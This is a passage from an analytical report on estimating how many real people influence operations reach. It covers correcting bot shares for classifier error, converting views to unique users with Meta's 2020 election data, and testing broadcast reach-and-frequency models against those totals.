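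Sensitivity is the fraction of real bots that the classifier flags. Specificity is the fraction of real people that it leaves alone. If the true bot share is *p*, the classifier flags some bots and wrongly flags some people:

**flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)**

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, where the same problem arises with diseases:

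**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a classifier flags 40% of 1,000 accounts as bots and has a specificity of 0.9. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the true share of bots is (0.4 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%. As a check, 500 bots yield 350 correct flags and 500 people yield 50 false ones, for a total of 400. If AI writes the bots' posts so well that the classifier catches only half of them, the true share becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%. The classifier flags 40% of accounts in both cases, but the number of real people falls from 500 to 250.

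| Sensitivity | Specificity | True bot share when the classifier flags 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 57% |

The raw 40% is correct only by luck, as in the fourth row, where missed bots and falsely accused people happen to balance.

The correction can also give impossible answers. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the same example gives a bot share of 150%. A classifier that catches three bots in ten cannot flag 40% of accounts unless it also flags people much more often than assumed, so one of the assumed rates must be wrong. Similarly, if the classifier flags only 5% of accounts and its specificity is 0.9, the formula gives a negative share, because such a classifier should flag 10% of accounts even when there are no bots. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the classifier flags bots and people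 at nearly the same rate. The denominator then approaches zero, and small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the estimate.

The correction also divides the sampling error by the same denominator, which makes it larger. If the 40% comes from a random sample of 400 accounts, its 95% margin is about 5 points either way. After correction, the margin is about 8 points at a sensitivity of 0.7 and 12 points at 0.5. Both margins are smaller than the 25-point gap between the two corrected estimates. Narrowing that gap requires measuring the error rates better, since checking more accounts reduces only the sampling error.

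Those rates are hard to measure well. Researchers usually test a classifier on bots that somebody has already caught. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer, then the most popular classifier for Twitter, on 4,134 accounts that they knew to be bots or people. Its scores were imprecise, worse for accounts in German than in English, and drifted over three months. A specificity measured in one language and year shouldn't go into the formula for another language or year.

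AI makes a bot classifier's measured sensitivity go out of date faster. For the NATO study, the Israeli company Cyabra found inauthentic accounts that used AI-generated text and images to join existing conversations, whereas older bots had posted in bulk. The study sensibly recommends looking at timing and relationships between accounts, which are harder to disguise than the wording of one reply. But until somebody tests a classifier on recent AI-run accounts, an estimate has to use a range of sensitivities, with the low end well below the published figure.

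Excluding the accounts that belong to the operation is no substitute for all this. In DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), a Chinese bot network was amplifying videos about the US election that closely resembled Matryoshka's. An analyst who had removed every Russian account would have left the Chinese bots in the audience. (Several accounts under one operator also cause trouble for capture-recapture, which assumes that each identity is a separate individual.)

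### From accounts to views

A corrected bot share still isn't the human share of views, for two separate reasons.

Bots' share of views can differ from their share of accounts because bots may view more often. Suppose 100 bots and 900 people open a post on X, and each bot loads it 50 times while each person sees it twice. Bots are 10% of the accounts but produce 5,000 of the 6,800 views, or 74%. X's rules allow one account to add more than one view, so a supplier of bot views doesn't need 200,000 accounts to produce 200,000 views.

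Outsiders can see who commented on a video, and sometimes who liked or shared it, but not who watched it, so studies of bots are mostly studies of commenters. Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov, Kelm and colleagues (2026), in *Фабрика суспільної думки* ("The factory of public opinion"), a project of the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, analysed 94 million comments on 116 YouTube channels. They attribute more than 8 million of these, roughly one in twelve, to 42,000 bots, about 190 comments each. This doesn't mean that one viewer in twelve was a bot, or even one commenter in twelve, since few ordinary people leave 190 comments.

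The relation between commenters and viewers depends on how readily each group comments:

**bot share of commenters = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × h)**

Here *b* is the bot share of viewers, *r* is the fraction of bot viewers who comment and *h* is the fraction of human viewers who comment. If 2% of viewers are bots, half of the bots comment and 1% of people do, then bots make up 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0098), or about 51% of commenters, even though 98% of the audience is real. In a case like Matryoshka, where nearly all the views may be fake and the accounts behind them don't comment, *r* is zero. The few comments could then all come from people, and a classifier would find no bots among the commenters even if almost none of the viewers were real.

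Some operations buy views to look popular, while others buy comments to look as if they represent public opinion. Using the bot share of one to estimate the bot share of the other can therefore be wrong by a factor of fifty in either direction. Correcting the estimate would require the platform's records of who viewed the post. Without them, researchers can use comments to study the conversation but can learn little from them about how many people watched.

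Follower counts are no better as a measure of human audience. In September 2026, several independent Russian outlets, including Meduza, gained thousands of suspicious Telegram subscribers in what looked like a bot attack, according to Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026). Someone other than a channel's owner may have sent the bots that follow it.

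### When fake views bring in real ones

Fake views may also cause some of the human views that remain after they are subtracted, since a high count can make people more likely to watch a post and software more likely to recommend it. Castaldo and colleagues raise this concern about YouTube, which corrects inflated counts days or weeks late. Before the correction, an inflated video looks more popular than it is and may get recommendations it wouldn't otherwise have had.

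The best experimental evidence on how inflated counts affect human views comes from music rather than politics. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) built an online music market with 12,207 participants and songs by unknown bands, then reversed the popularity ranking that participants saw. For most songs, the false popularity became real as people chose songs that appeared popular. But the best songs recovered in the long run, and the false ranking reduced the total number of downloads. Some of the people drawn in by a fake count evidently don't like what they find. A high count would probably also attract some people to a fabricated news clip, though perhaps fewer than to a song, and nobody has measured how many.

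According to 黃, Matryoshka's operators tag mainstream media accounts and mass-email fact-checkers, asking them to investigate the claims. A debunking article spreads the story to people who would never have seen the original post. A count of 200,000 views makes it easier to persuade an editor that the story matters, which may be the main reason for spending the €13.

These induced viewers are real people, so they belong in the estimate of reach. Subtracting bots correctly estimates how many people saw the material, but not how many would have seen it without the bots, which one would need to know to judge whether buying views works.

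Matryoshka's one great success before the midterms doesn't settle that either. In February 2025, the network posted a false video claiming that the US Agency for International Development had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. reposted it. Oremus and Jiménez credit Musk's repost with the breakthrough, and there is no evidence that bots helped bring the video to his attention. They report over 4 million views for the clip, while The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* gives more than 13 million, plus 12 million for a thread that summarised it. The Insider adds the two and calls the result a "reach" of over 25 million, though it is a total of views rather than people.

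That post needs its own estimate of the human share, whatever the right total is. Suppose the 134 failures had 50,000 views each, 2% of them human, and the success had 13 million, 90% of them human. The failures would contribute 134,000 human views and the success 11.7 million. An analyst who measured the human share on a few typical posts and applied 2% to everything would estimate 260,000 human views for the successful post and miss about 97% of the campaign's human views.

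## What platform records show about views and unique users

The broadest exposure records that academics have been able to analyse are Meta's, covering the 49 deceptive networks that Appel and colleagues studied around the 2020 US election. They include both views and unique users for the same posts, so researchers can calculate the actual frequency, or average number of views per user.

The team included academics and Meta employees. Meta paid for the research and prepared the data, and the academics had the final say over the text.

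### How the study counted

Appel and colleagues counted adults in the United States who used Facebook or Instagram on at least one day between June 26, 2020 and February 15, 2021, about 250 million on Facebook and 160 million on Instagram. The study covered 49 networks that Meta removed between June 2020 and November 2021, including some that Meta caught only after the election. Thirteen had a strategic goal, and the other 36 were run for money, usually from clicks on websites full of adverts. Many of those 36 operated from the Balkans or South Asia.

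Facebook counted a view when a post was on screen for more than a quarter of a second. Instagram counted one when even a single pixel of a post was on screen for any length of time.

The totals leave out the networks' own accounts, anyone under 18 and anyone outside the United States. They also leave out exposure through comments and through reshares in private messages, although the marketing firm Rally Forge used comments heavily. Adverts are counted separately, and adding people who saw only adverts raises the Facebook total only slightly, from 36.79 million to 37.33 million.

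These exclusions already account for the target share and remove the operators' own views. The last step is to divide the remaining views by frequency.

### Views per user

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the networks' posts | 175.24 million | 69.65 million |
| Users who saw at least one | 36.79 million | 2.98 million |
| Share of active adult users | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| Views per user reached | 4.76 | 23.4 |
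| Share of views from the most exposed 1% of active users | 55% | 96% |

The Instagram average of 23.4 views per user mostly reflects one network, a group in Mexico and Venezuela whose most common hashtags included "mexicanmemes". That network had 68.6 million of the 69.65 million views, and its viewers averaged 24 views each. Among the eight networks that reached at least 1,000 Instagram users, the average ranged from 2.4 to 36 views per user. The 23.4 figure, which was used in one of the earlier estimates for DFRLab's YouTube channels, is therefore weak evidence about Instagram in general, because it mainly describes a meme network with devoted followers.

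Instagram's counting rule may also have inflated the figure. Instagram counted one view for a post with several pictures and another for each picture seen, so someone who swiped through five pictures added six views.

The Facebook figures are more useful because they cover more networks. Among the 41 networks that reached at least 1,000 Facebook users, the median was 2.8 views per user. Forty of them averaged between 1.2 and 5.9, and the other, a small network from North Macedonia, averaged 28. An investigator who knew only that a network had a million American Facebook views, counted under the same rule, could guess that it had reached between 170,000 and 830,000 accounts. That range is wide, but much narrower than the factor of eleven that came from mixing platforms.

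The pooled frequency of 4.76 is higher than that of any of the three biggest networks, which lie between 3.3 and 3.9. Many people saw more than one network. Someone who saw Rally Forge three times and a Kosovo network four times counts as one user with seven views. Frequency therefore rises as an analyst adds networks together, and somebody who has found a single network should use single-network figures. (The same totals can also serve to test the reach models that broadcasters use.)

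### A few users saw most of it

Few Facebook viewers had close to the average of 4.76 views. The most exposed 1% of active users, 2.51 million accounts, generated 55% of the views, or about 38 each. The other 34 million viewers averaged 2.3.

The Instagram figure of 96% is much less extreme than it sounds, because the 1% is a share of all active users and only 1.85% of those users saw anything from the networks. If all of these viewers had seen the same number of posts, 1% of active users would still have had 54% of the views. On Facebook, where 14.6% of users saw something, equal viewing would have given the top 1% only 7%. Appel and colleagues are right that exposure was more concentrated on Instagram when measured across all active users. Among people who saw at least one post, it isn't clear that views were more concentrated on Instagram than on Facebook.

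Reach was also uneven across networks. Three of them reached nearly 80% of the Facebook users who saw any of the content, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 each. The number of posts doesn't explain the difference. Truthmedia, a network run from a dozen countries, published about 15,000 Facebook posts and reached 2 million American users, while Rally Forge published about 7,000 and reached 13.4 million. As with Matryoshka's posts, the total can't be estimated well from a few typical cases.

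Among survey participants who saw any of the networks' posts in the 41 days before the election, those posts made up an average of 0.3% of their views of political content on Facebook. At the 99th percentile, the share was 3%.

### Rally Forge and the people who reshared it

Rally Forge's accounts directly reached 1.27 million Facebook users, and reshares by accounts outside the network reached 13.0 million. About 0.9 million people saw the material both ways, so the total audience was 13.4 million. About 12 million people, 90% of the audience, saw Rally Forge's posts only through these reshares.

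People whom Rally Forge reached directly saw an average of 7.2 posts from its accounts, while those it reached through reshares saw an average of 2.3 reshared posts. The posts on the firm's own accounts therefore had about 9.2 million views, or 21% of the 44.1 million total. Counting only those posts would miss 90% of the people reached.

Suppose instead that the investigator somehow had all 44.1 million views but knew the frequency only for direct viewers. Dividing by 7.2 gives 6.1 million people, less than half the true number. For one of the Kosovo networks the same mistake is far worse, as the Facebook figures that Appel and colleagues give for individual networks make clear:

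| Network | Users reached | Reached directly | Total ÷ direct | Views per direct viewer | Views per indirect viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, United States | 13.37 million | 1.27 million | 10.5 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Kosovo, hacked comedy page | 10.46 million | 3.64 million | 2.9 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Kosovo, pages run by a fake American | 9.65 million | 0.47 million | 20.7 | 36.0 | 1.9 |
| Pakistan, 676 fake profiles | 2.41 million | 2.26 million | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
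| Truthmedia | 2.01 million | 1.59 million | 1.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The second Kosovo network had 35.6 million views. Dividing by 36 would give about a million people, when it reached nearly ten million.

No single multiplier converts a network's direct audience into its total audience, because the ratio between them ranges from 1.1 to almost 21 (fourth column). The Pakistani network reached nearly all of its audience directly, and an investigator who multiplied its direct audience by Rally Forge's 10.5 would have estimated 24 million people instead of 2.4 million. Investigators can instead look at how often outsiders reshared the posts. American users reshared the networks' posts 5.9 million times in total, including 4.9 million reshares of Rally Forge's posts and about 7,000 of the Pakistani network's.

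Only 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw network posts reshared any. Jennifer Pan, a senior academic on the project, says in Stanford's *Research reveals financial motives behind deceptive political posts* that networks with outsized reach "have to gain traction among ordinary users".

An experiment run at the same time gives some causal support. Meta randomly gave some consenting users a feed without reshares, and the proportion who saw any network post fell by about a third. That drop is smaller than expected from the table, perhaps because people also see reshared posts outside the main feed. These users also saw somewhat less content overall, and too few participants saw network posts to tell whether exposure to them fell more than exposure to other content.

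There is no equivalent split for Instagram. Users there could reshare a post only to their Stories, which are separate from ordinary posts, and the study counted only views of the original posts. The 2.98 million therefore excludes any indirect audience the meme network had.

### Facebook's numbers for the Internet Research Agency

Facebook's best-known exposure figure is much older, and people often quote it without the qualifications that came with it. It concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, whose staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 election. Facebook published four numbers in about a month:

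- In October 2017, Schrage (2017), in *Hard Questions*, put the number of Americans who had seen at least one of the agency's 3,000 or so adverts at 10 million. Schrage was Facebook's head of policy and communications, and described the figure as the product of the company's "best modeling".
- On November 1, the company's general counsel gave the Senate a revised estimate of 11.4 million for the adverts (Stretch (2017), in *Testimony of Colin Stretch*).
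- Stretch added that about 29 million people had been "served" posts directly from the agency's pages, which had published some 80,000 of them over two years.
- Including people who might have received the posts because others shared, liked or followed them, Stretch's best estimate was that approximately 126 million "may have been served" something.

Apart from a small revision to the first, the numbers are consistent, because they cover adverts, then unpaid posts, then posts that other people passed on. The increase from 29 million to 126 million, a ratio of 4.3, is the same effect as in the Rally Forge case.

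People who are served a story may not see it. Facebook served the average American about 220 stories a day, and few people can have scrolled through all of them every day. Appel and colleagues mention the 126 million for context and rightly call it potential exposure. Comparing it with their 37 million does not show that the Russian operation was more than three times as large, because the 126 million covers two years instead of eight months and includes posts that may never have appeared on anyone's screen.

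Stretch's testimony also allows a rough estimate of how often people received the agency's stories. Americans received over 33 trillion stories in the period, and about one in 23,000 came from the agency's pages. That makes roughly 1.4 billion deliveries, or about 11 for each of the 126 million people. As with the later networks, a small group probably received far more than the average.

Even the company that held the records changed its estimate of the advert audience by 14% within weeks. The total is also weaker evidence about the vote than most people who quote it suppose, because 56% of the adverts' displays came after the election.

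### The Twitter study

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the same operation without Twitter's logs. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines between April and November 2016. They found 786,634 posts from accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign governments, 86% of them from Russian accounts. One percent of the respondents had 70% of the exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% had 98%.

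These are potential exposures, because a post in a user's timeline counts whether or not the user scrolled to it. The top 1% of 1,496 people is 15. If their timelines held 70% of the Russian posts, each had about 32,000, or well over a hundred a day, and they are unlikely to have read them all. Counting only posts that appeared on screen would probably have shown less extreme concentration, though nobody outside Twitter could check. With only 15 people in the top group, one or two unusual accounts could also change the 70% figure considerably.

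In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent was exposed to no Russian posts in any given week. The average was about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts a day from national news media.

Most of the exposure again came through ordinary people. By election day, 75 to 80% of it came from retweets, mainly by accounts that the respondents had chosen to follow. The Twitter data are much weaker than Meta's, but both indicate that an operation's own followers are a poor basis for estimating its audience.

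Eady and colleagues extrapolated from their sample to a rough national total of at least 32 million potentially exposed users. Twitter had published a figure of 288 million views. The ratio of the two, nine views per user, is meaningless despite looking plausible, because Twitter's figure covers ten weeks and an early, shorter list of Russian accounts, while the 32 million covers potential exposure over eight months.

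### How far to trust Meta's counts

Appel and colleagues call their totals a likely lower bound. That is right for accounts, since Meta didn't catch every network and didn't keep all the data on those it caught. Meta had usable data on only four of one Bangladeshi network's 358 accounts, pages and groups, so the study's figure of 5,182 Facebook viewers for that network must be far too low. Instagram's logs are also missing for five days in October 2020, in the middle of the campaign.

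The totals are less clearly a lower bound on the number of people reached. Appel and colleagues assume that each account is one individual, and say they could not tell when somebody had several. The 250 million active Facebook accounts roughly equalled the number of Americans of voting age, and not every adult uses Facebook. If seven in ten did, those accounts would belong to about 175 million people. If the extra accounts also saw the networks' posts as often as their owners' main ones, the 36.79 million viewers would be about 26 million people, with nearly seven views each. People probably use second accounts less, so the real correction is likely to be smaller. Even so, a total that undercounts the accounts an operation reached can overcount the people.

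Some of the viewers may not be people, because removing the 49 networks' accounts leaves any other fake accounts among the users. The researchers also removed accounts that Meta predicted to be fake, but only from their separate survey sample on Facebook.

The split between direct and indirect exposure also depends on Meta's judgment. Meta decided which accounts belonged to a network and which merely had ties to it, and despite repeated requests, it gave the academics only a limited explanation of how. If Meta mistook some of Rally Forge's own profiles for ordinary users, some of the apparent public enthusiasm was the firm resharing its own posts. That seems unlikely to account for most of the 13 million viewers, but outsiders cannot check.

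All of these posts date from before operators had today's generative AI. Many of the profit-seeking networks copied articles from American news sites, which took little effort even then, so AI may save them less work than it saves an operation like Rally Forge, which had people inventing and running its profiles. If such an operator can now run thousands of accounts, it might reach more people directly and depend less on strangers to reshare its posts. Meta's data can't show whether that has happened.

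An analyst who applies the median of 2.8 views per user to an AI-made Facebook campaign in 2026 assumes that people's habits and Facebook's way of counting views have not changed since 2020. Habits may be roughly the same, but Facebook's public counter is now looser than the study's quarter-second rule, so it will show more views for the same audience.

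## Estimating unique viewers with broadcast reach and frequency models

Meta could count the users who saw the deceptive networks' posts because it kept a log of every view. Television companies have no such log for broadcasts, but advertisers still want to know how many different people saw their adverts. Since the early 1960s, statisticians have built models that estimate the number of people from the total number of exposures. An investigator can quickly apply these models to a view count, but the models also require a measure of how unequally people watch, which a view count doesn't provide.

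### From ratings to gross rating points

A programme's rating is the percentage of the universe that watches it, and a rating point is one percent. If 6 million of a country's 50 million adults watch the evening news, its rating is 12. An advertiser with one slot on the news each weekday gets 12 points five times, or 60 gross rating points (GRPs) for the week. Since GRPs equal reach (as a percentage) times frequency, the 60 could come from 12% of adults who watch all five evenings, 60% who each watch once, or anything in between. Dividing GRPs by 100 gives the average number of views per member of the universe, written *m* below, which is 0.6 here. Unlike frequency, this average includes people who saw nothing.

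To separate reach from frequency, an analyst needs the exposure distribution. Danaher (1987), in *Predicting Magazine Audiences with a Loglinear Model*, defines it as the proportion of the target population that sees none, one, two or up to all of the adverts. Only the "none" group matters for reach:

**reach = 1 − share of the universe with zero exposures**

Each model below estimates the size of that group.

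### Random viewing

Suppose that *V* views fall at random on *N* people. Any one view misses a given person with probability 1 − 1/*N*, so all of them miss with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*V*. For a large population this is very close to e^(−*V*/*N*), and *V*/*N* is *m*. The result is the Poisson model:

**reach = 1 − e^(−m)**

The news advertiser's 0.6 views per adult would reach 45% of adults, between the extremes of 12% and 60%.

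Viewers differ in how much they watch, which lowers the reach of a given number of views. Heavy viewers' views mostly go to people who have already seen some of the operation's content, while light viewers are more likely to see none. The Poisson estimate is therefore an upper bound whenever some people are more exposed than others and views are otherwise random. If an operation got 5 million views in a country with 10 million active users, *m* is 0.5 and the upper bound is 3.9 million people.

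The Poisson ceiling can fail if a platform spreads views more evenly than chance would. Advertisers can limit how often one person sees an advert, and a feed may avoid showing anyone the same post twice. If nobody sees a post twice, its reach equals its views. The ceiling is more reliable for a campaign of many posts, where the same people can see several different ones.

### Unequal viewing

The usual way to allow for differences between viewers is to give each person their own average rate of viewing, and to suppose that these rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The number of views per person then follows the negative binomial distribution, and averaging the chance of seeing nothing over all the rates gives:

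**reach = 1 − (1 + m/k)^(−k)**

The parameter *k* measures how evenly people watch. As *k* grows, the formula approaches the Poisson one. A small *k* means a few people do most of the viewing. The standard deviation of the viewing rates is the mean divided by the square root of *k*, so it equals the mean at *k* = 1 and is about three times the mean at *k* = 0.1. With an average of one view per member of the universe, reach is 63% under the Poisson formula, 50% at *k* = 1 and 21% at *k* = 0.1.

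Television campaigns once had a *k* near 1. MediaVillage's *Many Brands Are Using Very Low Reach Campaigns* describes "the old days" of 400 GRPs, 80% reach and a frequency of 5. At 400 GRPs (*m* = 4), the negative binomial gives exactly 80% reach at *k* = 1, whereas random viewing would give 98%.

In the column, Bill Harvey, a consultant to the ratings company Nielsen, examined 7,648 recent campaigns in Nielsen's database, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. The campaign with the highest reach used broadcast television, internet-connected television, phones and computers. It bought 1,480 GRPs and reached 89.5% of people aged two and over. Another bought 2,735 GRPs on connected television alone and reached 12.0%, who saw the advert an average of 228 times. The first result implies a *k* of about 0.74 and the second about 0.017. Harvey notes that some campaigns may have targeted narrow groups, such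 as people about to buy a car, for which the proper universe is smaller. Even so, the second campaign reached less than a seventh as many people as the first with nearly twice the views.

In 1971 the advertising agency JWT finished PREFACE, a model that used the negative binomial to predict the full frequency pattern from total ratings alone. According to *An international model for the prediction of television coverage and frequency distribution*, the approach worked in many other countries, and a country using it might not need the considerable expense of continuous panels and meters. A panel is a recruited sample of people who let a measurement company record what they watch. The same approach would work for an investigator with only a view count only if *k* stayed much the same from one campaign to the next, but *k* differs by a factor of more than 40 between Harvey's two campaigns.

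### Regular schedules and the beta-binomial

A broadcast campaign has a fixed number of slots, so nobody can see it more often than the number of times it ran. The beta-binomial model builds this in. As Monash University's *Beta Binomial Model* explains, each person has a fixed probability of the behaviour on each occasion, and the probabilities vary across people according to a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are α and β. With *n* slots, the share of people who miss all of them is:

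**β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+n−1)/(α+β+n−1)**

A programme's rating and the share of its viewers who return for the next episode are enough to fix α and β. Suppose a weekly programme has a rating of 20 and panel records show that half of one week's audience watches again the next. Then 10% of people see both episodes and 30% see at least one. The parameters that fit are α = 1/3 and β = 4/3, and multiplying out ten terms leaves 45% who miss every episode. Ten weekly adverts, worth 200 GRPs, would therefore reach about 55% of people. If the panel had shown no loyal audience, and everyone had the same 20% chance of watching each week, the reach would be 89%.

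Danaher credits Agostini with the first known attempt to estimate a schedule's reach, in 1961, but the method did not work for British magazines. Metheringham introduced the beta-binomial model in 1964, and researchers later applied it to television. Tests showed that Metheringham's version overestimated reach and did not reproduce the characteristic shape of the exposure distribution. In a 1982 survey of media directors at the 100 largest advertising agencies, only about a third thought that their models came within five percent of the real distribution.

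Part of the trouble is that some people, such as subscribers, always read a particular magazine, and a smooth curve can't represent them well. Danaher's model for a single magazine therefore adds a separate segment of definite readers, an idea Chandon proposed in 1976. The data came from a 1985 survey of 5,201 New Zealanders, who reported whether they had looked at each of 40 magazines in a recent period and how many issues they usually read. The issue counts show how loyal a magazine's readers are, and the yes-or-no answers show how much two magazines' audiences overlap. For schedules with several magazines, Danaher's model made significantly smaller errors than a popular extension of the beta-binomial.

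People's media habits also change over time. *A Nonstationary Model of Binary Choice Applied to Media Exposure* reports that the beta-binomial model performed very well on exposure to magazines and television, but that its long-term projections were consistently biased. To address this, the paper lets each person's probability of exposure change over time. An investigator estimating the audience of a network that has run for years faces the same problem, because the network's followers may have changed.

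Another approach, used by Panaggio, Fok and colleagues (2016) in *Prediction and Optimal Scheduling of Advertisements in Linear Television*, adds up the new viewers at each airing, meaning those who saw none of the earlier ones. They point out that this number can't be calculated from the impressions in each slot alone, because it depends on who watched several slots. They approximate the new viewers at each airing by multiplying its audience by the share who missed each earlier one.

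If three airings each have a million viewers, and half of each audience saw any given earlier airing, the estimate is 1 million + 500,000 + 250,000 = 1.75 million people. But if the repeat viewers are the same half-million fans each time, the third airing also brings 500,000 new people, and the reach is 2 million. Panaggio and colleagues acknowledge that their formula underestimates reach when there is a committed core audience, and that it can overestimate reach when the same episode is repeated within a week.

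These estimates are feasible for television because the schedule repeats. Panaggio and colleagues found daily and weekly cycles in realistic simulated viewing data, so last month's audience overlap between two slots is a fair guide to next month's. Ipsos MediaCT's *Probability Modelling* (2012) describes the industry's shift from the early formulas of Agostini and Metheringham to models of individual respondents. Broadcasters measure past reach with a panel and use the models mainly to predict the reach of schedules that haven't run yet.

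### The models on Meta's totals

The totals from Appel and colleagues show what these models would have told somebody who had only the views. On Facebook, the deceptive networks' posts had 175.24 million views in a universe of about 251.5 million active adult users, which makes *m* about 0.70. The Poisson model gives 1 − e^(−0.70) = 50%, or 126 million people. The true figure was 36.8 million, so random viewing overestimates the reach by a factor of 3.4. (The resemblance to the 126 million Americans in Facebook's estimate for the Internet Research Agency is a coincidence.)

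Since the true reach is known, it is possible to work backwards to *k*. The value that gives the right answer is about 0.064:

**1 − (1 + 0.697 ÷ 0.064)^(−0.064) = 1 − 11.9^(−0.064) ≈ 14.6%**

Viewing on Facebook was very concentrated, with a spread about four times the mean. Facebook's *k* of 0.064 can't be assumed to hold for other social media. Instagram had 69.65 million views among about 161 million active adults, or 0.43 each. With Facebook's *k*, the model predicts that 12.3% of them, or 19.8 million people, saw the content, nearly seven times the actual 2.98 million. Instagram's *k* is about 0.004.

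| Value of *k* | Predicted Facebook reach | Predicted Instagram reach |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewing (Poisson) | 126 million | 57 million |
| 1 (the old television rule) | 103 million | 49 million |
| 0.2 | 65 million | 33 million |
| 0.064 (fits Facebook) | 37 million | 20 million |
| 0.004 (fits Instagram) | 5 million | 3 million |
| **Actual reach** | **37 million** | **3 million** |

The same mistake can also produce an underestimate. Applying Instagram's *k* to Facebook would put Facebook's reach at 5 million, about a seventh of the actual figure. The same 175 million Facebook views could come from anywhere between a few million and over 100 million people, depending on *k*, which nobody can determine from the view count.

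Meta's looser counting on Instagram explains only part of the gap. Even if half of the Instagram views were artefacts of the counting rule, Facebook's *k* would still predict 14.5 million people, about five times too many. The crude method of dividing the Instagram views by Facebook's frequency of 4.76 gives 14.6 million, which is also far too high but closer than the more sophisticated model's 19.8 million.

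Even within Facebook, the *k* for all 49 networks combined doesn't fit a single network. Rally Forge's posts had 44.1 million views, from which a *k* of 0.064 predicts a reach of 20 million people instead of the actual 13.4 million. For the Kosovo network run by someone posing as an American, it predicts 18 million instead of 9.65 million. The two networks fit a *k* of about 0.027 and 0.018, respectively. Different networks reached partly different people, so combining them spreads the views more evenly and raises *k*.

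The negative binomial also misstates how views were distributed across the Facebook audience. With *k* at 0.064, it predicts that the most exposed 1% of active users would have about 32% of the views, or 22 each. They actually had 55%, or 38 each. An analyst who chose *k* to match the 55% would get about 0.023 and a predicted reach of about 19 million, half the true number, so knowing the top 1%'s share would not have been enough to estimate reach accurately. The Facebook audience combined a small group of very heavy viewers with many people who saw one or two posts, and one smooth curve can't fit both.

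Outdoor advertising has a similar problem. In a bachelor's thesis, *Modelling bivariate exposure distributions for Out of Home advertising*, Backers (2022) fitted models to the movements of 3,612 people past 23 advertising sites in central London. The models handled low numbers of exposures adequately but failed at the extremes, such as people who pass the same bus shelter every day.

Models of this kind are more useful when a platform has disclosed the true reach once. Goerg (2014), in *Estimating reach curves from one data point*, showed how to draw a whole curve of reach against impressions from the final total of each. The method did only slightly worse than curves fitted to several points. The formula, which also appears in *Advertising on YouTube and TV* (Goerg, Best and colleagues, 2015), a Google study of American television campaigns, can be rearranged for people reached at least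 once:

**1/reach = 1/GRPs + (1/known reach − 1/known GRPs)**

The formula predicts that if the Facebook networks had kept posting until their views doubled, from 69.7 to 139.4 GRPs, their reach would have risen from 14.63% to 16.3%, or about 41 million people. The negative binomial with *k* at 0.064 predicts 45 or 46 million. The two forecasts of the additional audience, about 4 million and 9 million, differ by a factor of two, but the forecasts of the total are only about 10% apart. An investigator who has a platform's count of users from the day of a takedown can therefore update it for later views with some confidence, as long as the network keeps posting similar material to similar people.

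### What recommendation feeds change

A television channel offers everyone the same programme at the same time, but a recommendation feed selects different content for each user, so there is no fixed set of slots that everyone could have seen. The beta-binomial model requires the number of such slots. The negative binomial does not, but it assumes a stable distribution of viewing rates, which several features of feeds tend to disrupt.

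Someone who watches one synthetic war report to the end may be shown another, so watching can raise their rate of viewing, but the models assume that each person's rate is fixed. Appel and colleagues have some evidence that ranking matters, since participants whom Meta randomly assigned a chronological feed saw less of the networks' content. As with the feed without reshares, they may have seen less only because they used Facebook less overall.

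The heaviest viewers differ from the rest. Viewers of the networks' posts were older and more conservative than the average American user, spent more time on Facebook, and were much more likely to be in the top 20% for exposure to untrustworthy sources. Views of a campaign about a football team or a celebrity could be distributed quite differently across people, even on the same platform in the same month.

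Reshares bring in strangers who may see only one post. On average, Rally Forge's indirect audience saw far fewer posts per person than its direct audience. When a post spreads unusually widely, it adds many people with one view each, which raises both views and *k*. Repeatedly recommending a clip to the same enthusiasts adds views but lowers *k*. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from the rise in the view count alone.

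Television audiences also include both loyal and occasional viewers, but a panel measures the mixture, which for the evening news changes little from week to week. An influence operation may have one runaway success among more than a hundred failures, as Matryoshka did, so its audience one week is a poor guide to its audience the next.

The models can overestimate online reach even when researchers have records of what individuals watched. In *The Optimal Mix of TV and Online Ads to Maximize Reach*, Jin, Goerg and colleagues (2013) used a panel's records of YouTube viewing to predict how many people an advert would reach, assuming that every eligible video view was equally likely to show it. In all five German campaigns that they checked, the prediction was higher than the reach that the panel measured, by only 5% in one campaign and by roughly a third in the other four.

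Jin and colleagues consider the match reasonable because three of the five errors fell within the margin of error. They attribute the other two to targeting, which their model left out. That is probably right, but all five errors were in the same direction, which suggests that YouTube generally spread adverts less evenly across people than the model allowed. This hardly affected their combined estimates for television and YouTube, because television supplied most of the reach, but it would matter more for an influence operation that runs only online.

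Better models exist for advertising on the web. Danaher's *Modeling Page Views Across Multiple Websites* (2007) extended the negative binomial to several sites whose audiences are correlated. In a test on nearly 3,000 internet advertising schedules, the new models were significantly more accurate than earlier ones. Advertisers can fit such models to records of who visited which sites, but investigators of influence operations don't have those records.

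### Reach from grouped data

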